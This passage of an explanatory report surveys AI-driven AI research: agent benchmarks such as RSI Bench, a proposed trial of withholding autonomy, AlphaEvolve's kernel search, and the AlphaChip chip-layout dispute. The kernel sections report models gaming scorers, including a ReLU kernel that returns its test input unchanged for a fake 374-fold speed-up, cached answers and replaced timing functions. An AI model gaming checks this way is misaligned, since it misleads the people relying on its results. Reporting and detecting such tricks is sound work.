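Tests of agents working alone avoid these problems because no people take part. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models cheaper to run. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. In each task, the agent receives a working solution, the code and data behind it, and up to 12 hours on an H100 chip. It may test its ideas as often as it likes, and a hidden test then scores its final submission:

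score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solution solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap. A submission worse than the starting solution gets a negative score.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Agents did better on infrastructure tasks and on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves.

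These percentages are hard to interpret. They compare agents with a theoretical best, not with human researchers, and that best may be out of reach. For some tasks it is zero error, but no model can predict every word of a text, because the writer could often have chosen a different one. This may partly explain why pre-training scores are so low. Yi and Gosai also accepted a task only if it was still hard for the strongest models, and the headline score averages three attempts, whereas a company could make many attempts and keep the best. A model can score under 30% here and still match human experts on TasteVal, which compares models with humans. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier.

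Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the same conclusion from early results on another test, InnovationEval. Both conclusions concern AI that does the research by itself. A self-improvement loop that includes people can work with less capable models, depending on why those models fail when working alone.

According to Yi and Gosai, agents tend to stop too early, test the wrong ideas and look for shortcuts. Stopping early hardly matters if a researcher decides every next step. A researcher who checks the work may notice a shortcut, such as a solution tuned to the visible test. But choosing the wrong ideas to test would be just as bad in an AI that only advises, and a researcher who trusted it would waste time and computing power.

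### Agents on open-ended questions

RSI Bench still specifies exactly what the agent should improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a harder test called a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished research paper, so it can't find the answer online. That paper's authors then grade the agent's work. The experimenters tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

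The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors clearly rejected both papers. The experimenters identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes research good enough to publish.
- When they found a flaw in the design of the research, their fixes were unimaginative.
- They were bad at backing out of dead ends.
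- They kept poor track of their time and computing budget.
- They gradually drifted away from their instructions.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have favoured approaches like their own. But they knew better than any outside reviewer what progress was possible.

A human supervisor could prevent several of these failures by setting the standard the work must meet, watching the budget, repeating the instructions and stopping work on dead ends. The lack of imagination is harder for a supervisor to fix without supplying the ideas.

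METR has found a similar contrast on a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update of METR's capability tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Code can be checked automatically, which provides a clear training signal that is missing for choosing a research direction.

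The update was necessary partly because the older tasks had become too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

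Doublings of the time horizon may not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens estimates, like Tadepalli's, that treat every doubling since 2023 as automating an equal share of the remaining human work. It matters less for comparisons between recent models, whose horizons are all well past 30 minutes.

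In all these tests, agents are good at building and running things but worse at deciding what is worth building. A model without autonomy loses only part of what it does well, because it can still write the code. Quick feedback can make up for some of the weakness in judgement, as on TasteVal, but on open-ended problems current models would need a lot of human direction whether they advised or acted.

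### From single tasks to a whole laboratory

| Source | Who does the work | What differs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers | Code completion or no AI | Time to finish one program |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google engineers | Three coding aids or no AI | Time to finish one task |
| Cui and colleagues | Company developers | Access to Copilot or not | Tasks finished per week |
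| Becker and colleagues; METR | Open-source developers | Any AI tool or none | Time per task |
| Yi and Gosai | Agents | Which model | Share of the gap closed |
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Agents | Which research question | Verdict of the paper's authors |

The trials with people measure how long existing tasks take. They don't show what developers do with the hours they save, or whether AI leads them to choose better tasks. The agent tests measure whether a model succeeds without help, but a model that fails alone may still be valuable to someone who can correct it.

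Neither trials of people with AI help nor tests of agents working alone measure how fast a whole laboratory progresses. If only one engineer in a hundred gets a better tool, that engineer's experiments start sooner. But when all hundred have it, they compete for the same chips, and many experiments join the queue sooner without running sooner, so the laboratory may gain less than a trial would suggest.

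### The missing trial

None of these trials compares how the same researchers perform with the same model when it can act and when it cannot. That comparison matters most for the policy of withholding autonomy, because it would measure how much the policy slows research. It should have three arms to separate two effects of using an agent, which are that people no longer have to paste in code and launch runs, and that they no longer decide before each step.

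| Arm | What the model may do | Who decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Read what the researcher shows it, and reply | The researcher, who also carries it out |
| Approval | Edit files and run experiments, one approved step at a time | The researcher |
| Agent | Edit files and run experiments freely within a budget | The model |

Each researcher would complete a two-week project in each arm, in random order and with the same allowance of chips. The organisers would set the projects, so that researchers couldn't hold back the ones they would rather give to an agent. Some projects should have a hidden numerical test, as in RSI Bench, and others should be open-ended, with expert judges who don't know which arm produced the work.

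The main outcome would be how many calendar days it takes to reach a fixed standard. The trial should record hours of human work and chip-hours separately, because an agent might save much of one and waste the other. Timing the whole project also addresses the problem METR had when developers worked on several things at once.

Other differences between the arms could distort the result. Most engineers now use agents every day and may be out of practice at working from advice, so they would need training first. Agents also tend to use far more computing power for their own reasoning, which the organisers would have to equalise or at least report. Researchers in the approval arm might approve everything without reading it, which the organisers could check by inserting a few flawed proposals and counting how many people catch them. People who refuse to work without agents would still stay out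 of the trial, though higher pay might persuade some to join.

If the approval arm were nearly as fast as the agent arm, keeping a person in charge of every step would barely slow developers or a self-improvement loop. If agents were ten times as fast as both other arms, withholding autonomy would slow the loop substantially.

The results of Becker and colleagues give a rough idea of how large a trial would need to be. If research projects varied as much as their programming tasks did, a trial comparing two arms would need about 25 projects in total for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in speed, and about 360 for a 1.2-fold difference. At two weeks per project, the smaller trial would take roughly one researcher-year and the larger one 14. Research projects probably vary more than bug fixes, so the true numbers would be higher, but a large AI company could run at least the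 smaller trial.

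## Kernels and algorithms written by models and scored by programs

A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a large model runs the same few kernels over and over, so a small improvement to one can save a lot of chip time. A program can test a new kernel by checking that its output is correct and measuring how long it takes. People decide what to speed up, and a model only has to suggest code.

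### How AlphaEvolve searches

The best-documented system for this kind of work is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. DeepMind calls it a coding agent, but it fits the description of a fixed search loop, because an ordinary program decides what happens next and the language model only answers prompts. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in their white paper *AlphaEvolve* that the loop then repeats five steps:

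1. It picks an earlier program from a database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the person has supplied.
3. The model replies with a change, written as lines of code to find and lines to put in their place.
4. The loop applies the change, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

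In one example, the program trains a network to recognise images. The prompt shows an old version that got 79.6% of images right and the current version, which gets 86.2%. The model replies that the network is too small, increases the number of layer blocks from three to six and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. The loop then trains the new network and records its accuracy.

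The loop can give each proposal a small, quick test first, so that it spends little time on most bad ideas. The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a search that always builds on the best program so far can get stuck.

The model doesn't need a long-term plan because each prompt contains everything it needs to make one suggestion, and the database preserves what earlier suggestions achieved. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, compares the process to natural selection, which also produces elaborate designs without planning them. One of AlphaEvolve's best programs came from 15 successive changes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best ones so far, results were worse on both problems they tried. On one of these problems, using only a small language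 model also produced worse results than the usual mixture of small and large ones.

The loop as a whole does run without a person. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of replies from its models. Approving just 1,000 proposals at five minutes each would take a person 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Such searches would therefore be much slower if a person had to approve every step, but almost unaffected by a rule that only stopped models from choosing their own next steps.

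People still have to decide what to measure, which can be quick or very slow. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover hidden constraints and find scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

### Savings at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, and the white paper report these gains:

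| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | What the gain applies to |
|---|---|---|
| How a kernel divides up matrix multiplications | 23% faster | One kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model |
| The same kernel | 1% less time | Gemini's whole training run |
| How data centres assign jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Google's computers worldwide |
| Low-level code for attention, a core operation in language models | About 32% faster | One kernel used to run a finished model |

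The first two figures describe the same improvement. A chip can't hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel multiplies them in smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that come before and after. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size and timed each candidate on real chips. DeepMind collected matrix shapes from engineers, used half of them to guide the search and kept the other half to test the result. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong.

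The search took days. The announcement compares this with weeks of expert effort, and the white paper with several months.

The 0.7% comes from a very short formula. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if many of its processor cores are idle. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free cores that a new job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula gives each machine a score, and Google's scheduler prefers the highest:

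score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms favour machines where the job would use similar fractions of the free cores and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores −2.5, because the job would take a quarter of each. A machine with 16 cores and 10 GB free scores −7.5, and choosing it would leave 14 cores free but only 2 GB of memory. DeepMind tested the formula in a simulator using records of past workloads, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain.

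### The most a faster kernel can save

The two training figures reveal roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel used. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If that shortened the whole run by 1%, then:

kernel's share of training time = 1% / 18.7% ≈ 5%

By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only about 5%. That would save about five days in a three-month run, while AlphaEvolve's improvement saves just under a day. If every operation in the run became 23% faster, training would take 19% less time.

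A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a very expensive training run but adds little to the pace of AI progress. Eth and Davidson cite 28% a year as the typical rate of improvement for algorithms in general, and at that rate researchers gain 1% about every two weeks. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that these gains take months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that previously took people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

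Some of the gains outside Google were much larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran some of its models about four times as fast. These companies' code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's most important kernels, which specialists had already tuned. If so, loops like AlphaEvolve may help weaker AI developers catch up more than they help the leaders move ahead.

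Such developers don't have to build the loop themselves. Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for its cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). There are also open-source versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Kernels that only looked fast

AlphaEvolve's models see the scores of earlier attempts. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models without any feedback, which is closer to advice alone. They gave seven models about 250 programs written with PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and asked for a faster kernel for each. The models couldn't run their code. Each gave five separate answers per program, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one.

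Under the benchmark's usual rules, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. After Zhang and colleagues made two corrections, they were 0.88 times as fast.

The larger correction was to the comparison with PyTorch. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits that can make some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, and engineers can turn them on in PyTorch with a single line of code. Under the usual rules, PyTorch runs with these circuits off, so a model's kernel could look very fast just by using circuits that most engineers already use.

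The other correction dealt with kernels that exploited the test. One problem asked for a faster version of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues caught such tricks by also testing each kernel on negative, larger and much smaller numbers.

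The average of 0.88 understates how useful the models are. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the problems, and a team could keep PyTorch's version for the rest. If a program spends half its time on kernels that the model makes 1.3 times as fast, and the rest is unchanged, the whole program runs about 13% faster. These models are also several months old, and a team that ran each kernel and gave the model the results would probably get better kernels.

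Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, let agents test and revise their kernels. Working at Nvidia, they took 235 problems from 124 AI models and compared each kernel with the fastest time the chip could possibly achieve. A chip can do only so much arithmetic per second and move only so much data, so:

shortest possible time = the larger of (arithmetic needed / fastest arithmetic rate) and (data to move / fastest transfer rate)

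A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a baseline program and 1 if it reaches the limit. The agents' median score was 0.732, so they removed about 63% of the avoidable time. If a baseline kernel takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel with this score takes about 68. Further work could make it at most 1.4 times faster on the same chip.

Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for exploiting the scorer. Some kernels saved the answer they computed during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. Others did their work outside the timed part of the program or replaced the timing function. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of trick. In one, the model called the original code and then passed the result through a new kernel that did nothing.

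A model doesn't need long-term goals to produce such tricks. Training that rewards high scores can teach them, and a search loop can then spread them, since it builds on whatever scores best. A fake 374-fold speed-up would outrank every legitimate kernel in the database and shape many later prompts. The replaced timing functions show that a model that executes nothing itself can still affect the computer that runs its code, so a search loop needs secure isolation.

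But people have to inspect only the best of thousands of candidates. For the attention kernel, AlphaEvolve's scorer compared every proposal with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Better automatic tests reduce this work further, although Lin and colleagues still have a person review any kernel before adopting it as a new baseline.

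### Fewer operations on paper

Speeding up a kernel usually means doing the same arithmetic more efficiently. A method that needs less arithmetic would be more valuable. In 2026, AI produced two famous results of this kind, but neither is known to make AI training faster.

Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the ordinary way takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and in November it published another that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how several mathematicians then proved the October result in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent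 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become extremely large. The number of operations is closer to *C* × n^2.25, where *C* is a constant that can be enormous. Such a method beats the ordinary one only if *C* is smaller than n^0.75. For *n* = 16,384, which is large for a matrix in AI training, *C* would have to be below about 1,450. If *C* were a million, the method would help only when *n* exceeded 100 million, and a matrix of that size has 10 quadrillion entries.

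A method with fewer multiplications may still run more slowly, because it can do more additions and move more data. Nvidia's special circuits are also built to multiply small tiles in the ordinary way. Maier concludes that the result "would not change practical computing".

The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method takes about n × log n steps. OpenAI's AI-written work in 2026 reduced this to about n times the square root of log n, and proved that no method of the usual kind can do better. For a signal with a million values, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The new method would be at most about 4.5 times as fast if its constant factor were as small as the old one's, and a larger constant could easily cancel the gain. Most of a language model's training time also goes to matrix multiplication,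 so a faster Fourier transform would barely affect it.

AlphaEvolve's results show the same difference between theory and use. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. This was the first improvement in 56 years, and it attracted much more attention than the rule for choosing tile sizes. But the tile rule was the one that shortened Gemini's training, and it did so without reducing the number of multiplications.

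The proofs are still good evidence of how much a model can contribute by answering questions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) that OpenAI posed about 4,000 research questions and that the results it selected averaged about three hours of model thinking each. Software can check a formal proof, so mathematics also has an automatic score. But that score measures whether a theorem is true, and a true theorem may be no use to an AI company.

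### Which research has a cheap score

Non-autonomous models need the least human time where a program can judge their work quickly and the score measures something the company wants.

| Work | Automatic score | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Correct output and running time | Whether the winner exploits the test |
| Job scheduling | Capacity saved in a simulation | Whether future jobs will resemble past ones |
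| Details of circuits | Same function, with less area and power | Whether to build the new version |
| Training methods and data | Error of a small trained model | Whether the gain will persist in a large model |
| Research direction | No reliable score | Almost everything |

The computing time needed for each score matters as much as the score's accuracy. If it takes a minute to test a kernel, one chip can test 1,000 of them in 17 hours. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, which might be enough to train a small model. Testing 1,000 candidates would then take 100,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 1,000 chips. Nobody can search this way when each test is a full training run that takes months. Search loops can therefore find promising training methods on small models, but people must decide which ones to test at larger scale.

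Kernel improvements compound, but each kernel eventually reaches the chip's limit. If a training run achieves 40% of the arithmetic its chips can do, perfect low-level code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. That would equal almost four years of typical algorithmic progress at 28% a year, but the company could gain it only once. By comparison, Josephson estimated that the transformer alone produced a gain of 10 to 50 times in large models.

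New chips and new model designs bring new kernels to optimise, so companies can expect further savings as long as hardware and models keep changing. Lin and colleagues argue that human engineers can't keep up with both indefinitely. But kernels alone could drive accelerating progress only if each new model found larger savings than the last, and hardware limits make that less likely with every round.

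Kernel-writing models may help AI research more by making new ideas faster to test. An unusual network design often looks slow at first because nobody has written good kernels for it, so a team may drop it. If a model can write those kernels in days instead of months, the team can test the design fairly. Some of those designs could bring much larger gains than any kernel, but researchers would still have to choose the designs and run the experiments.

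## The dispute over AlphaChip and Google's AI chips

Faster kernels get more out of existing chips. AI could also help design better chips, and in 2021 researchers at Google published evidence that it had. Their system, later named AlphaChip, decides where the parts of a chip should go. Google used its layouts in TPUs (tensor processing units), the company's own AI chips. AlphaChip can't write, plan a project or answer a question. If it improved the chips on which Google trains AI, then a narrow system with no general agency helped speed up AI development, and a company could use such systems even if it gave its reasoning models no autonomy. Whether AlphaChip improved those chips has been disputed for more than four years.

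### Arranging the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. A block contains millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits, and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger and mostly memories. A list called the netlist records which parts need wires between them, but not where the parts go.

Floorplanning means arranging all this on the chip's surface. AlphaChip does the hardest step, macro placement. Commercial design software then fits the standard cells around the macros and draws the wires. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, so the chip uses more power, and some signals may arrive too late for the chip to run at its intended speed.

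*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that started the dispute, describes engineers spending months arranging the parts of a chip and waiting up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt. Trying every arrangement is impossible because there are more than 10^2,500 ways to put 1,000 clusters of parts on a grid of 1,000 squares. The board game Go, by comparison, allows roughly 10^360 different games.

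### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip lays a grid over the block, typically about 30 squares each way. It puts the largest macro on one square, then the next largest on another, until it has placed them all. A much older method then positions the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters, by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does AlphaChip receive a score:

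reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The program estimates the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains all the connected parts, then adding its width and height. If three connected parts sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, and the estimate is 7. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed.

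This score is only a proxy for the speed, small size and low power use that the engineers want. Commercial software can measure those qualities, but it is far too slow for training AlphaChip, which learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and needs tens of thousands of practice layouts.

A graph neural network represents the block's parts as points and their connections as lines, and describes each with a set of numbers. The network repeatedly updates each connection's numbers from those of the parts it joins, then updates each part's numbers from the average of its connections. After a few rounds, a part's numbers reflect its whole neighbourhood. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 finished layouts. They then joined it to a second network that chooses a square for each macro.

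AlphaChip is also trained on other blocks before it lays out a new one. Pre-training on 20 TPU blocks took 48 hours, and AlphaChip then spent up to six hours on each new block. This pre-training is the main difference from earlier placement programs, which start from scratch on every block.

Specialists call AlphaChip an "agent" because it makes a series of choices, but in practice it is closest to a fixed search loop. Each choice is a square on a simulated grid, and a person supplies the chip block and decides whether to use the layout.

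### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip on five TPU blocks with RePlAce, a leading academic placement program, and with the layouts Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. Three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable. In total across the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used 3.8% less power, 2.8% less wire and 2.6% less area than the engineers' layouts. Most of the power saving came from one block, and the other four together used only 0.9% less power. In every block, the most delayed signal was less late than in the engineers' layout, but the total lateness of all signals was higher in three of the five.

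The best-known claim is that AlphaChip produces such a layout in under six hours. That figure excludes 48 hours of pre-training, a detail given in the paper but not in its abstract. The omission matters little if many blocks share the pre-training, which adds about two hours per block when spread over 25 blocks.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), by three of the same researchers, lists the layouts that Google has sent for manufacture: 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

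Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020, in which Google's chip engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20. But Google has not named the programs or released the layouts, and Goldie and colleagues say that licence terms forbid them to publish such comparisons.

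### Four challenges

The first challenge came from another group of researchers at Google, who wrote the paper "Stronger Baselines" with some outside co-authors. "Stronger Baselines" compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, but less often as the search goes on.

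Mirhoseini and colleagues had compared AlphaChip with annealing too, but their version of annealing could only swap, slightly shift or flip macros. The second group also let it move macros long distances and shuffle several at once. With these extra moves, annealing found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time, according to *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). The group used 20 confidential TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. On one of the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's.

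Google did not let the group publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues say an internal committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

The second challenge came from the University of California, San Diego. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) extends a study the team presented that year at ISPD, a chip-design conference. By then, Google had released most of AlphaChip's source code, but two important functions were available only as compiled programs, so the team worked out how they operated and rewrote them. It then tested AlphaChip without pre-training against annealing and a commercial program from Cadence on three public designs. According to Markov's summary, Cadence's program produced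 the best layouts, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip.

| Design | AlphaChip | Annealing | Cadence's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 32 hours | 12.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| BlackParrot | 51 hours | 12.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| MemPool | 81 hours | 12.5 hours | 76 minutes |

Cadence's program also placed the standard cells in that time, which the others left to a later step.

The third challenge was Markov's own paper, published that June. He ran no new experiments but checked the two critical studies against each other and against the *Nature* paper. He concluded that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the original research had substantially undermined its integrity. He pointed out that Google reported results for only five blocks, that the "manual" layouts came from engineers who had used commercial placement software, and that the blocks used for pre-training might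 have closely resembled those in the test. He also suggested reasons Google might use AlphaChip even if it weren't the best method. Companies often use their own tools even when these are slightly worse, and many blocks don't limit a chip's speed.

In September 2023, *Nature*'s editors attached a note to the paper saying that they were investigating, and they began a second round of peer review.

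Most of the people involved had a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work. Markov was a co-author of "Stronger Baselines", as he acknowledged in his 2023 paper. Goldie and colleagues say that he later held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher in San Diego, helped create RePlAce and was one of the *Nature* paper's reviewers.

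Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, another co-author of "Stronger Baselines", in March 2022. He was a senior engineering manager whose duties included evaluating the company's chip-design project. Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accuses Google of wrongful termination and of breaking California's whistleblower protection law. By Markov's account, the complaint also alleges that people at Google knew before the paper was submitted that commercial tools did better, which conflicts with what Goldie and colleagues say about the blind test. Goldie and colleagues also cite a sworn statement from a Google investigator that Chatterjee had said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that a judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case in July 2023,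 a ruling that did not address whether AlphaChip worked.

### The reply and a second test

*Nature* completed its review in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote one of its editors as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September, the journal published an addendum with more detail about the method and removed its note. At the same time, Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

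Two months later, Goldie and colleagues published their reply to the critics. Their main objections to the 2023 study were:

- **No pre-training.** They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with a version that had never seen a game.
- **Too little computing power.** The San Diego team used 8 graphics chips instead of 16, and 26 programs to generate practice layouts instead of 512.
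- **Training that stopped too early.** On the four test cases for which the team had published training curves, AlphaChip still seemed able to improve.
- **Unrepresentative chips.** The designs used manufacturing processes known as 45 and 12 nanometre, whereas Google's blocks used much newer ones, for which wiring problems are different.

These objections were reasonable, particularly the first, since AlphaChip's central idea is to learn from earlier chips. Cheng and colleagues responded with new experiments, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained version, increased the number of practice programs to 256 and trained for twice as long as recommended. They also added 7-nanometre versions of their designs. On the one 7-nanometre block Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs scored slightly better than Google's published runs, which suggests that they were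 using AlphaChip correctly.

They then ran each of their three designs in three manufacturing processes, making nine test cases. The first two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Method | Average wire length compared with AlphaChip | Less total signal lateness than AlphaChip | Computing used on one large design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 10% shorter | In fewer than half the cases | 896 processor-hours |
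| Human experts | 10% shorter | In all nine | None reported; under 12 hours' work |
| Cadence's program | 21% shorter | In six of nine | 2.6 processor-hours |

AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on the same large design. It beat annealing on signal timing in most cases, so the common summary that a 1980s algorithm beats it is too simple. But the human experts achieved better timing than AlphaChip in every case, and Cadence's program always produced shorter wires with a tiny fraction of the computing.

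Pre-training helped less than Google's results suggest. On designs with 133 macros, it made little difference to how long AlphaChip took to find a good layout. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed completely when trained from scratch but succeeded when pre-trained. Annealing still scored better on that design, and took 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189.

The experiments also showed why a layout with a good score may not make a good chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts of one design and compared their scores with the final measurements. In any pair of layouts, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. The link might look stronger if bad layouts were included. Total lateness also varied greatly by chance, from 60 to 355 nanoseconds over nine runs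 on the same design. One layout per block, as in the *Nature* paper, is therefore weak evidence about timing.

### What outsiders can check

The new tests settled some points and left others open.

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Has Google used AlphaChip's layouts in several TPUs? | Yes, according to Google; critics mainly question what this proves |
| Was the original comparison with annealing a strong one? | No; a better version of annealing gets a better score on most public designs |
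| Does AlphaChip secretly depend on positions from commercial software? | Apparently not; removing them made little difference in the newer version |
| Is AlphaChip the best method on public designs? | No |
| Is it the best method on TPU blocks? | Only Google has the data to tell |
| Did the researchers commit fraud? | They deny it, and *Nature*'s review upheld the paper |

The third answer favours AlphaChip's creators. In 2023, the San Diego team found that starting positions from commercial software improved some results by up to 10%, and critics treated this as an undisclosed contributor to AlphaChip's performance. The team's later tests with newer code did not show the effect, and Goldie and colleagues report that it was also absent for a TPU block.

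TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better than public designs do. According to Markov, parts fill only about 60% of the area of TPU blocks, leaving more room than on many commercial chips. Google can also pre-train on many real blocks from earlier TPUs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the researchers advise outside users to pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this but had to make their practice blocks by flipping and shifting a few designs, and they got worse results than with Google's pre-trained version. AlphaChip could therefore work very well inside Google but be mediocre elsewhere. By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results, whereas other researchers had reproduced Cheng and colleagues' own annealing results.

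A fair test would use perhaps 20 recent blocks that AlphaChip had never seen, from Google and at least one other company. An independent laboratory could hold the designs under a confidentiality agreement. Each method's supporters would tune it themselves, within the same limits on time and computing, and would run it several times to allow for luck. The same commercial software would then finish every layout, and engineers would judge each layout's power, speed and area without knowing which method had produced it. The computing used for pre-training should also count, divided by the number of blocks that benefit. Licences are now less of an obstacle, since Cadence lets researchers publish the scripts and results that Cheng and colleagues needed.

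### From AlphaChip to Ricursive Intelligence

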